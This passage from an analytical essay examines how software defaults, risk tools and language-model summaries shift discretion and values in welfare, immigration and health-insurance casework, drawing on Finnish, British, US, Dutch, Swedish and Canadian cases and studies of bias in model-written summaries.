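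The earlier formula for the implied trade-off can include this extra work. Suppose the program proposes refusing a waiver. Let *p* be the chance that the debtor can repay without hardship, L_refuse the harm of a wrongful refusal, L_waive the harm of a wrongful waiver, and *c* the weight the official gives to the extra work of granting one. She refuses when (1 − *p*) × L_refuse is smaller than *p* × L_waive + *c*, which happens when *p* is above

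**t = (L_refuse − c) / (L_refuse + L_waive)**

If she thinks a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful waiver, L_refuse is 4 and L_waive is 1. With no extra work, her threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If she minds ten minutes of paperwork as much as one wrongful waiver, *c* is 1 and the threshold falls to 0.6. She now decides as if a wrongful refusal were only one and a half times as bad, although her opinion of the two errors hasn't changed. An official who had come to care less about hardship could produce the same figures. Retraining might help in that case, but she needs a shorter form.

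Justifications help supervisors catch careless or corrupt decisions, but requiring one for every decision would cut her output to 18 cases a day. To save time, the agency could require one in a random tenth of cases, whichever way she decides. At 30 cases a day, that would take the same 30 minutes, and she could reject all six proposals she disagrees with.

### A Finnish default that outlasted the legal limit

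A default can also affect how long a decision lasts. In Finland, officials may reduce social assistance, a last-resort benefit, if a recipient refuses work without a valid reason. Until February 2026, the law allowed reductions of up to 20% for a first refusal and up to 40% for repeated refusals, for at most two months at a time. A reduction also had to leave the person enough for a dignified life and not be otherwise unreasonable, so officials had to consider each recipient's circumstances.

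*Challenges for individual assessment in digitalised welfare administration* (Tuomola and Saikkonen, 2026) compares this law with six versions of the guidelines for officials, issued between 2017 and 2023. Kela, the national insurance institution, took over the benefit from municipal welfare offices in 2017. Its officials work from documents in a central computer system, without meeting the applicant.

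The 2018 guidelines stated that the reduced amount would carry over by default into later decisions, so the reduction would continue unless an official acted to end it. For a hypothetical benefit of €500 a month, a 20% reduction costs the recipient €200 if it lasts two months and €600 if it lasts six.

The guidelines' wording also favoured reductions. The law forbids unreasonable reductions, while under the 2017 guidelines officials were to consider whether a reduction could be "deemed reasonable". The guidelines allowed reductions below 20% or 40% but did not explain when to use them.

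In August 2023 Kela removed the instructions that had implied continuous reductions and told officials more firmly to use their discretion. But it also removed the instructions on smaller reductions and required hearings to be in writing, when officials could previously hold them by phone. The number of reductions rose significantly that year, and in practice officials applied flat rates. Tuomola and Saikkonen suggest that the discretion "may remain largely symbolic".

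The study is based on documents, not observation of officials, so it cannot show how much the default or the guidelines contributed to the rise. The case still comes close to value drift, because the law on reductions stayed the same while flat rates replaced the individual amounts it was meant to allow. It is not a pure case, because Kela's legal unit wrote the guidelines and so chose at least part of the change.

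### The Home Office tool and the cost of saying no

The British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool uses hand-coded rules to suggest which case staff should work on and what action to consider next. Critics say staff have to give reasons for rejecting a suggestion but not for accepting one. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the data protection regulator. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

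The Home Office had already defended the tool in a freedom of information dispute, which the same regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), described in its *Decision notice* (2024). The department said that it set no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject unsuitable ones. It also said that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail, and that staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in another system to carry it out.

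This last point weakens the criticism somewhat. If entering the action takes five minutes and explaining a rejection takes three, rejecting is quicker. But the lack of a target does not mean the two choices take equal effort, and encouraging people to reject does little if they don't have the time. The tool also returns cases in order of priority, so a person near the bottom of the list may wait or escape enforcement for months without any official having decided that they should.

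The tool's screens and user guides would help show how much work each choice takes. The Home Office released the guides with parts blacked out, arguing that people could use the details to evade immigration control, and the Information Commissioner agreed. By May 2026 Privacy International had reported no outcome to its complaint. The claim about unequal reasons is plausible, but without this evidence outsiders cannot yet judge how much the inequality affects decisions.

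### A tool that stopped recommending release

Much better evidence comes from the United States, where changing a tool's options had a measurable effect. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone it wants to deport, an officer may have to decide whether to detain that person or release them, sometimes on bond, while the case continues. Since 2013 officers have used the Risk Classification Assessment, a program that rates a person's danger to the public and risk of flight and recommends what to do.

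ICE gradually removed its risk assessment tool's lenient recommendations. An analyst who examined ICE's data for the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) concluded that the tool could no longer recommend bond from about February 2015, or release from about June 2017. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, dates the second change to 5 June 2017. From that day the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also made it refer cases two-thirds less often, and it began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

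Officers could still release people, as an ICE spokesman told a reporter in 2018, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. But Hausman found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions before the change to around 5% after it. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

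Before the change, these officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people but almost none of its recommendations to detain them. In practice, an officer needed the tool's recommendation to release someone but not to detain them. Hausman suggests this may be because officers lack independence, as they answer to supervisors in a way that judges do not. If so, the release recommendation had protected officers who followed it, and ICE's change took that protection away.

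The tool was only one cause of the tougher approach. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) found that officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, just after Donald Trump took office, and that the June change formalised this shift. The earlier shift cannot easily explain a sudden drop in June. But ICE also changed the tool's flight-risk scores, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from the effect of the missing recommendation.

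ICE's management chose the new settings, so this was a policy decision, not value drift. To an individual officer, though, the change may have looked like a run of riskier cases. Because ICE made the change in software, outsiders had to work out when it happened from data the NYCLU obtained under freedom of information law.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later raised a different concern, that ICE might release dangerous people. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises the inspector general's June 2024 report, which found that ICE had not assessed 33% of the people it detained. An article in the law journal of the American Immigration Lawyers Association, AILA (2026), gives the previous year's figure as 43% and reports that ICE released only 3% of the people whom the tool recommended detaining. The inspector general recommended that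 officers document their reasons, especially when they departed from the tool. Written reasons make decisions easier to check, but if a tool never recommends release, a rule like this adds much more work to releasing people than to detaining them.

The government has since taken a harder line openly. In July 2025 an ICE memo, quoted in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*, announced that the department had "revisited its legal position on detention and release authorities". Under the new position, ICE must detain many people it could previously release on bond, including those arrested inside the country after entering illegally. Officers have little discretion left in these cases, whatever the tool recommends. ICE was holding an average of 66,000 people a day in July 2026, according to Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s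 Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste*. Several federal courts have ruled against the policy, and the Supreme Court has agreed to review it. The memo affects far more people than the 2017 change did, but it stated a legal position they could challenge.

### Targets for staying close to a prediction

Disagreeing with a tool can also hurt an employee's performance review. This is one of the issues in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, which sells Medicare Advantage plans. The US government pays these private health plans to cover people eligible for Medicare, mostly those over 65. UnitedHealth's naviHealth business has a tool, nH Predict, that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

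InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 15 days, 1% is less than four hours. The goal would be looser if it applied to an employee's average. Suppose she has 20 patients with projected stays of 15 days each, or 300 days in total. She could then exceed the projections by three days overall. If one patient recovers slowly and needs eight extra days, she can make an exception and still meet the goal only if her other patients leave a total of at least five days early.

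UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides what it covers. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, said that staff use the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Even if so, a target could influence the staff who decide.

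UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the patients argue that it broke this promise by relying on the nH Predict tool. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on the tool's purpose, its expected savings, and how managers evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. The records must go back to 2017, before UnitedHealth adopted the tool, so that the patients can see what changed. The company does not have to disclose the source code, but the staff records may be more useful for this dispute because any target staff had for following the tool would not appear in its code.

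The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That fits the patients' account, but the company adopted a new way of managing claims along with the tool, so it is unclear how much of the increase the tool caused. A higher denial rate also does not by itself prove that the denials were wrong.

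No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until September to name the experts who will support their request to sue on behalf of all affected members. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

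### When staff cannot change the result

Some Australian critics object that staff can seldom change a computed result. Chaney (2026), a member of parliament campaigning for a law on automated decisions, writes in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* that the government is introducing automated tools in aged care and the National Disability Insurance Scheme "with little capacity for humans to override decisions". She refers to expert warnings about inaccurate results but gives no figures and does not specify what staff may change.

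An assessor who cannot change the final level of support may still be able to correct an answer or pass the case to someone who can override the result. If neither is possible, an assessor who sees that the result is wrong has a strong incentive to adjust the answers until the program gives a better result, as Colorado's caseworkers did when they entered fictitious data. The official record would then show no disagreement with the tool.

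The main argument for a fixed result is that two people with the same needs should get the same support, whichever assessor they see. Chaney accepts that automation can make decisions faster and more consistent, and says the government wants the efficiency gains. Her proposals include human oversight of high-risk decisions and risk assessments before agencies adopt a tool. She wrote that, as of April 2026, the government had not acted on the Robodebt commission's recommendation for a consistent legal framework for automation.

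### Judgment that never reaches the file

Requiring written reasons also favours some kinds of reason over others. *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* (Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen, 2025) draws on extensive fieldwork in the front-line offices of Nav, Norway's largest welfare institution. It describes caseworkers who search for clues like detectives, comparing several sources of information and making many small judgments about context and nuance. The caseworkers often don't document the reasoning that guides the search.

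An official who doubts a proposed refusal because of a doctor's letter can justify her doubt in one line. If she doubts it because the applicant sounded confused on the phone and gave a different answer from last month's, she needs a paragraph, and her supervisor has no easy way to check it. When she is short of time, she will probably reject the first proposal and let the second one stand. (Unwritten reasoning can also hide prejudice, which is one reason agencies ask for reasons in the first place.)

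A tool that learns from the agency's records has a related problem, because those records can omit the reasons for a decision. Suppose 100 debtors have the same income, rent and savings on file. Officials phone them, waive 40 of the debts and refuse to waive the other 60, but record only the outcomes. The tool can't tell the two groups apart. If it proposes the most common outcome for similar cases, it will propose refusing all 100. The 40 people in hardship will then get waivers only if officials still phone them and have time to reject the proposals. At 10 minutes each, those 40 cases take 400 minutes, almost a full working day.

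Once officials stop making the phone calls, new records will contain more refusals, and a tool trained on them will recommend refusal with more confidence. Even a language model that reads every letter and case note will miss calls that nobody documented.

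## Who gains the discretion that caseworkers lose?

In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis argued that discretion had passed from officials to the people who design an agency's software. In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens follow this up with newer Dutch cases and argue that software developers and data analysts in large agencies now hold much of this discretion, although the law still gives it to ministers and senior managers.

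### Decisions that no official sees

When a child is born in the Netherlands, the municipality registers the birth and the details go to the Social Insurance Bank, which pays child benefit. The bank's computer prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014, the computer decided 77% of cases. Officials handled the rest, either because the program had flagged a fraud risk or because the case involved another country, such as a birth abroad, and the database lacked information. When the child turns 6 or 12, the computer recalculates the payment, and parents get no written decision unless they ask for one.

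Income tax works in a similar way. Employers' payroll software reports wages, the tax authority fills in the return, and the taxpayer checks it. The computer decides about 90% of the 11 million returns a year. Fraud-risk rules flag the other 1.1 million or so for officials, who therefore see mainly returns that already look suspicious. If the program made a small mistake in ordinary returns, these officials would have few chances to notice it.

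The tax decision also sets a person's official income, which other agencies use to calculate means-tested benefits. Someone who decides what counts as income in one system can therefore affect payments in several others. Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies reused each other's data even when the definitions only roughly matched. Correcting an error was harder, because some systems did not let staff delete a wrong entry and they could only attach a note to it.

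Although people had written all these rules by hand, the programs had grown over so many years that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software.

### Developers propose and managers approve

The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines keeps a small group of developers in a building separate from its main operation. They are free to work on their own ideas for new applications and improvements, which they occasionally present to managers, who decide what to adopt. The developers have no formal authority, but Zouridis and colleagues conclude that in practice they steer much of the software's development.

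Agencies moved towards small changes like these after several large IT projects failed expensively. Such changes are cheaper and easier to undo, but they attract less attention. A minister may have to defend a new national system in parliament, while parliament probably won't discuss a new link between two databases.

Data analysts influence who gets lighter treatment by choosing which patterns to look for, though they don't decide anyone's case. At the fines agency they work out which debts are worth pursuing, and at the tax authority they identify taxpayers who can safely get fewer checks.

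The argument is plausible, but the chapter does not report how many of the developers' proposals managers rejected or changed. Managers would have real control if they turned down half of the proposals after discussing the effect on drivers, but mostly formal authority if they approved nearly all of them after a short presentation. Zouridis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied whether democratic checks on developers have kept up, and they make no claims about schools, courts or social work.

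If they are right, each choice also affects far more people. A harsh official with sixty cases a week affects about 3,000 people a year, while a harsh setting in the tax program could affect millions.

### Following a deadline from developer to applicant

Suppose a developer at the benefits agency notices that 1,000 waiver requests a month arrive without a bank statement. Officials spend 12 minutes phoning each of these applicants. She proposes that the program instead send a reminder, wait 14 days and then close the request. The regulation sets no deadline, so she picks 14 days because the agency's reminder software already uses that number for another letter.

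Of the 1,000 people, 700 send the statement within 14 days, 150 send it in the two weeks after that, and 150 never send it. The program therefore closes 300 requests, half of them from people who would have replied a little later.

| Person | What they know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The 14 days came from another letter | Who replies late, and why |
| Managers who approve the change | It saves 200 hours of phone calls a month | It shuts out 150 people who would have replied |
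| Tester | The program closes requests on day 14 | Whether it should |
| Official | The queue is shorter | Which requests never reached it |
| Applicant | The agency closed her request as incomplete | The regulation contains no deadline |

The managers formally made this decision, but they approved it to save 200 hours and never discussed how long a person in hardship should get to find a bank statement. The officials could have told them that people who replied late were often in hospital or between addresses, but nobody asked. The choice was easiest to notice at the approval meeting, where someone only had to ask what happens on day 15. After that, it would come to light only if an applicant appealed or an official went looking for closed requests.

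An agency can write down which kind of error it chooses to tolerate. According to Dedyaev, Washington State did this in the design document for the predictive model it uses to find young people leaving foster care who need help. Anyone who read the document before the launch could have objected.

### Curtailed, concealed or redistributed?

Researchers disagree about what happens to discretion overall. Some argue that computers curtail it by leaving officials fewer choices. Goldsmith and Yang (2026), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, argue that AI mostly redistributes it among front-line staff, managers and citizens. Jorna and Wagenaar, who studied Dutch subsidies in 2007, concluded that the technology had concealed it. Officials still interpreted the rules, but the system recorded their decisions without recording how much judgment went into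 them. Reports and work instructions had also replaced many of the conversations in which managers and lawyers might have learned about that judgment.

For example, an applicant for a waiver pays her sister $500 a month for a room and has no lease. The official can enter her rent as $500 or as zero, and the program grants or refuses the waiver based on that figure. The file shows a rent figure and an automatic decision. If officials gradually became stricter about informal rents, the values the agency acts on would change, but anyone reading the files would think the software had treated everyone alike.

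Each view fits some kinds of work. Officials enter nothing on most Dutch tax returns, so little front-line discretion is left to conceal. In Brazil, the environmental police adopted dashboards that let commanders follow patrols, and officers told researchers they had begun to favour what the dashboards measured, such as how often they patrolled. Commanders gained influence. But in the Spanish region of Valencia, inspectors kept full discretion over a system that flags possible irregularities in public contracts, and they told the IT staff how to improve it. Goldsmith and Yang take both cases from other researchers to illustrate a mainly conceptual argument. Their term "redistributes" could also suggest that the total amount of discretion stays the same, but they do not measure that total.

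In Rotterdam, nobody with authority decided who should have discretion. For *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing (2026) interviewed 34 work coaches, quality officers and team managers in 2021, when the city introduced a dashboard for the coaches who help unemployed people find jobs. The dashboard showed, among other things, when a coach had last contacted each client and whether a CV was missing. Most coaches saw themselves as "client coaches", who put personal contact first. A small group, mostly people involved in introducing the dashboard, were closer to "caseload managers", who used it to organise their work.

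National and local politicians had given little direction on how to use the data, so staff and managers were negotiating its use among themselves. Value drift could easily start this way. If managers began to judge coaches by the date of last contact, a coach might make ten short calls instead of one long visit, although the city had never decided that short calls were better. The study took place during the rollout and the pandemic, too early to show which idea of the job prevailed.

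### A robot caseworker in Sweden

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people, was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, the country's last-resort benefit. Its software robot is a hand-coded program that logs into the case system and copies information between programs, as a caseworker would. In *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022), a manager says the municipality filmed a caseworker and programmed the film into the robot. The municipality reports that the robot handles 85% of online applications at least partly and 30% entirely.

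A film shows what a caseworker does on the screen but not why, so it can turn one person's habits into everybody's procedure, though the municipality said it had first analysed the process thoroughly with its staff. It also automated approvals before refusals, because a refusal needs specific reasons and is harder to program. Caseworkers therefore still looked at the applications that the robot could not approve. This protected those applicants, but the reason seems to have been technical, and in 2018 the municipality was already working on automatic refusals.

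An earlier study of the town, *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making* (Ranerup and Henriksen, 2019), looked at which values staff, politicians and official documents associated with the change. The gains included legality, accountability, speed, lower costs and more trust in citizens. The losses included transparency and professional discretion, and some citizens got services they did not want.

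Some of these gains need qualifying. The municipality reported that 97% of applicants got a decision within a day in 2015, before the robot arrived, so that speed came from the online form and a simpler process. The municipality placed more trust in applicants when it stopped requiring bank statements and checked only about one application in ten. A politician said in 2017, "Now we trust the individual." In May 2019, however, the municipality began to require documents such as proof of rent with new applications, although a manager had acknowledged that people cannot always provide a formal contract.

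Staff comments about the robot show the loss of transparency. One caseworker said they did not tell citizens that a robot managed their application, only that it "is read automatically". A manager did not know how many citizens were aware that robots made decisions.

The unwanted service was help with finding work. Trelleborg had moved social assistance from social services to its Labour Market Agency, and the robot checks whether an applicant has an active plan for becoming self-supporting. A politician admitted that not everyone wants the plan, "but they get it anyway". Local politicians had openly chosen this priority, so the change was an authorised reform, and the software then applied it to every case.

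Both studies rely on people involved in the project. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen conducted eleven interviews with politicians, managers and caseworkers. They did not speak to applicants or check whether the decisions were fair or uniform.

Caseworkers elsewhere in Sweden also report benefits. Svensson's *The Role of Discretion from the Perspective of Social Work Professionalism* found in five municipalities that automation could leave more time for meeting clients and that staff felt more secure in using their discretion. According to Goldsmith and Yang, caseworkers in Malmö and Mölndal worked with local developers on the automated rules. They therefore gained some of the discretion that Dutch developers seem to hold alone. Busch and Henriksen's *Digital discretion*, a review of 44 articles, is less favourable to the profession. It suggests that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic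 values but weaken professional values and relationships with clients.

### What an agency gives up when it buys software

Suppose the benefits agency buys its waiver program from a company. The contract requires the program to process 95% of requests within five days but does not cover applicants without a lease. For those applicants, the company reuses a setting from its last customer that refuses them. An official later finds that this setting wrongly excludes 20 hostel residents a year. She could once have made those exceptions herself at almost no cost. Now the company wants $40,000 to change the program, and the 20 debts total $16,000. The agency might well decline to pay for the change, even though the regulation requires it to consider each person's hardship.

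In this example, the purchasing staff who wrote the contract gained discretion without handling a waiver, and so did the company's earlier customer. Copying software between public bodies can have the same effect. Trelleborg promoted its model to other municipalities, and twelve took part in a project to spread it in 2017 and 2018. A town that adopts a working robot avoids a lot of design work, but it may also adopt another town's idea of what a good applicant does.

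There is less evidence on whether private suppliers make agencies harsher. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Marston on Australian employment services, where outsourcing combined with automated classification of jobseekers made income support less tailored to individuals. But Dedyaev compared systems built by an outside contractor in Michigan, by the agency itself in New York, and by research teams elsewhere, and found that shifts towards control did not vary with the type of supplier. Six cases are too few to settle the question, but New York shows that building software in-house does not guarantee leniency.

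Language models could change this division of power, because an agency can give them instructions in ordinary language. A benefits lawyer can read an instruction like "allow for informal rent" more easily than decades-old code, and could write one too. But an instruction to "be flexible in cases of hardship" would leave the interpretation to the model.

### When a support tool becomes a control tool

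The power to change a system's settings matters most when the system can punish people. Dedyaev traced six American state and county welfare systems through official documents, court records and news reports, and scored each at two or three points in time on features such as the quality of appeals and who bears the consequences of errors.

New York's labour department introduced its fraud detection system for unemployment benefits during the 2020 emergency, then made it permanent. People could still appeal, but according to Dedyaev, the appeal board came to presume guilt, findings of fraud required no proof of intent, and claimants struggled to reach staff. The department publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of fraud but could not document the figure for state auditors. This comes close to value drift, because claimants lost protection in practice while the system's mandate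 stayed the same.

Michigan's and Illinois's systems also moved towards control, while the other three did not. Dedyaev found no case in which ordinary management moved a system back towards support. Washington's legislature strengthened the supportive side of its foster care system in 2018 and 2022, but Dedyaev counts those laws as outside intervention. This classification makes routine politics look more one-sided than it may be. The findings are also limited because one person did all the scoring, and systems that end up in court leave more documents than those that change quietly.

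Los Angeles County's system for preventing homelessness stayed supportive partly because it had no way to impose a sanction, such as cutting someone's benefits. Its developers could still change who was offered help.

### Slower effects on staff

When software takes over easy cases, the officials who remain can get more practice in judging hard ones, though a common worry is that they will get less. Suppose ten officials each decide 60 cases a week, six of them hard. Software takes over the 540 easy cases, and the agency keeps two officials for the 60 hard ones. Each now judges 30 hard cases a week, five times as many as before. But eight experienced people have left, and new recruits have no easy cases to learn on.

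In the Swedish interviews, staff reported having more time for complicated work, which is some evidence against a loss of skill so far. But many of those caseworkers had learned the job before the robots were introduced. The studies can't show how well someone hired afterwards would judge a case, so a long-term loss of skill remains conjecture.

There is better evidence that the jobs themselves change, as they did at the Dutch student grants agency. *Five bureaucratic roles in the age of digital transformation* found that the traditional street-level job in three large Scandinavian agencies had given way to five roles, including front-office staff, specialists, and citizens who serve themselves. It is less clear whether agencies then recruit different people. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen suggest that automation might let municipalities hire caseworkers with less education at lower pay, but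 Trelleborg still needed qualified staff for refusals and appeals.

Recruitment could also change an agency's values without changing its wage bill. A quality officer in Rotterdam told Kersing that some coaches might never learn to use the dashboard, and that this didn't show whether they were good at their jobs. If the city hired and promoted people comfortable with dashboards, it would probably end up with more caseload managers and fewer client coaches. Kersing's study was too short to test this.

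The last concern is that fewer people will be able to object. *Digital Sclerosis*, a conceptual article, warns that government workers may lose bargaining power as well as discretion. An official who reads only the cases a program rejects is also less likely to discover that the program has wrongly approved or closed others. This is reasonable conjecture, but it assumes that managers listen to people who notice errors. The agencies behind Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits carried on despite warnings from in-house lawyers.

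## What changes when an AI system writes the summary and the reasons?

An official who sees a risk score can still compare it with the file. A large language model, an AI system trained on text, can summarise files, answer questions and draft documents. When it summarises the file, it changes what she reads, and this can change her decision even if she agrees with everything in the summary, because the summary puts some facts first and leaves others out. The model may also write the letter that explains her decision.

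### Five steps in a case

Suppose the woman with the debt sends the agency a four-page letter. She explains that the late records were not her fault, that her rent has gone up, and that she would have to sell the car she drives to work. One accurate summary would be "Overpaid for eight months while working; states that repayment would be difficult." Another would be "Not responsible for the late records; would lose her transport to work." An official who reads only the first is more likely to refuse the waiver.

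A model can enter the case at several other points, and each time the official gives up a choice about emphasis.

| Step | What the model produces | What the official no longer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the file | One page from sixty | Which facts come first and which to leave out |
| Answering a policy question | A paragraph on what counts as hardship | Which parts of the guidance to read, including exceptions she wasn't looking for |
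| Recording a meeting | Notes from the audio | Which remarks deserve a line |
| Drafting the letter | Reasons for granting or refusing | Which reason carries the decision, and how much doubt to admit |
| Doing several steps as an agent | Collected records, a proposed decision and a letter | Where to look next, and when she knows enough |

She can make any of these choices herself by reading the original documents, but then she loses the time the tool saved. A fair assessment also compares the tool with how officials worked before, and someone with sixty cases a week was probably already skimming. A model may pick up a sentence on page 50 that a tired official would have missed.

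AI notetaking tools could help, because a recording could preserve some of the clues that caseworkers don't write down, such as a long pause before an answer. But a tool that turns an hour's conversation into half a page has to leave out nearly everything, and the audio doesn't capture a child's glance at a parent before answering. A social worker may also think a visit through as she writes it up. If she only checks a draft, she may correct its mistakes without asking what is missing.

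### When reasons become cheap to write

In *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, Auckland business school academics Bate and Lloyd (2026) make the most direct argument that AI-written summaries and reasons could change an institution's values. They write that generative AI "automates plausible language", producing the summaries, rationales and feedback with which organisations explain themselves. If anyone can have a confident, professional-sounding reason in seconds, they argue, people's sense of what counts as a good reason may change without anyone breaking a rule. They call this value drift, and define it as a gradual shift in what feels normal or acceptable as people adapt to what the technology makes easy and convincing.

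Bate and Lloyd illustrate these changes with three main examples. A manager uses AI to draft performance feedback and avoid a hard conversation, which makes the tone smoother but the manager's judgment harder to find. A policy team uses AI to generate a balanced justification for a contested decision, which makes the real trade-offs less visible. A sole trader answers customers instantly with generated replies, until good service comes to mean speed. Bate and Lloyd offer no measurements of how often such changes happen.

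The argument is plausible for casework because writing reasons has been a check on decisions. An official who tries to explain a refusal and can't find a convincing sentence may realise that she should grant the waiver. A model can supply a convincing sentence for either outcome, so she no longer learns much from trying. The difficulty of writing reasons has also protected some applicants by accident. In Trelleborg, caseworkers at first kept handling refusals because the reasons were hard to program. A language model can write those reasons, which removes the technical obstacle.

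Officials can also regain some discretion when reasons take less time to produce. The official with thirty cases a day had time to justify only three of the six rejections she wanted to make. If a model drafts each justification and she spends two minutes checking it instead of ten writing it, she can justify all six in 12 minutes. But her supervisor can no longer take a well-written justification as a sign that she thought hard about the case.

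Experiments suggest that writing with a model can also shift the writer's own views. In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on other political questions, even when they warned participants about the assistant's bias.

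These participants wrote briefly, with an assistant designed to be one-sided. An official who drafts sixty letters a week would use a model far more, but its slant would probably be weaker. If the drafts routinely presented repayment as the normal outcome and a waiver as a favour, she might come to see her work that way. The experiments can't show whether the effect would last or build up.

### The same care records for a man and a woman

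A slant in summaries is easier to measure, because researchers can change one fact in a file and see how the summary changes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias*, took a London council's long-term care records for 617 older people and made versions with the person's gender swapped. Llama 3 and Gemma, which Meta and Google released in 2024, and two models from 2019 then summarised both versions. The study produced 29,616 pairs of summaries, or 48 for each person, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*.

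Gemma's summaries used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. Gemma more often omitted similar needs in women or described them in milder terms. In an example from Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, the summary of an 84-year-old man's notes mentioned a "complex medical history" and "poor mobility", while the summary of the same notes about a woman suggested she was "independent" despite her limitations. Llama 3 used gender-neutral language.

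Because the two versions of a record differed only in gender, and the study compared so many pairs, chance or real differences in need are unlikely explanations. The result also fits the definition of value drift well, at least as a possibility. A council that replaced its staff's summaries with Gemma's could begin to give more weight to men's needs than to women's, although its eligibility rules were the same and nobody had chosen the change. (Staff may have had biases of their own, which this comparison doesn't measure.)

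The study counted words and did not measure hours of care. A social worker who reads "independent" might offer less help, or might ring the woman and find out that the word is wrong. Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, so the exact finding may be out of date. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, Rickman acknowledged that the research had found problems with one model but said that "more are being deployed all the time".

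Earlier models could distort a text much more crudely. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, 2026) examined summaries from a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had very little of the training that makes later models follow instructions and avoid harm. The model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and an appeal by Angela Merkel to help refugees as a case for immigration control. It turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism into dating advice based on gender stereotypes. It distorted texts from the United Nations and UNESCO less, perhaps because negotiators had already worded them to suit many cultures.

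Those results come from older models. A current model that reversed the meaning of a humanitarian speech would be failing at a basic task, and a caseworker who knew the original would notice. The Gemma summaries are a better guide to the kind of slant that can remain after more training, because each one looks reasonable alone and the slant appears only across many pairs. Neither study tested the models of 2026, so the current strength of such slants is unknown.

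### Progress in a child protection case

Some agencies want to use a model to follow cases over time. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. Each family had a plan of agreed activities, such as learning to control anger or working with a mediator, and caseworkers wrote notes on every visit and call. The researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1 to summarise each note and then classify whether it showed work on an activity in the plan. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes from 100 cases and labelled them by hand, consulting colleagues at the agency about the doubtful ones.

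They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than expected by chance.

| Length of case | Kappa | Unrelated notes wrongly marked as work on the plan | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 145 days | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146 to 232 days | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233 to 387 days | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388 days or more | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

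If half of 100 notes from a case in the third row actually concerned the plan, the model would correctly mark about 43 of those 50, but it would also mark about 23 of the other 50. More than a third of the apparent progress would be false. A manager reading these results might think that a family was working steadily on its plan when the case had gone in another direction, and this mistake would be more common for families with longer cases.

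Some of the errors came from the model and the way the researchers used it. The model treated any mention of safety or support as relevant, and it did not connect a hospital's initials or the term "Form 1" with a goal about mental health. Removing names also made it hard to tell which parent a note was about. A stronger model in 2026 would probably avoid many of these errors.

Other disagreements had no correct answer for a model to find. One family's plan called for the separated parents to work with a mediator, but they fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. Management might not count this as work on the plan, because mediation was not her job. But caseworkers also do such things to build trust, so it might count. In the longest cases, new problems such as a parent's house arrest made the plan out of date, and the notes moved away from it because the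 caseworkers were dealing with what mattered more.

A tool that tracks the plan therefore has to favour one idea of good work. If managers used it to judge caseworkers, someone who spent a week finding a safe home for a child could appear to have made less progress than someone who followed an outdated plan. Moon and colleagues built the tracker to explore these problems, not to put it into use, so the study shows how the choice arises but not how staff would respond.

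### Asylum interviews in Britain

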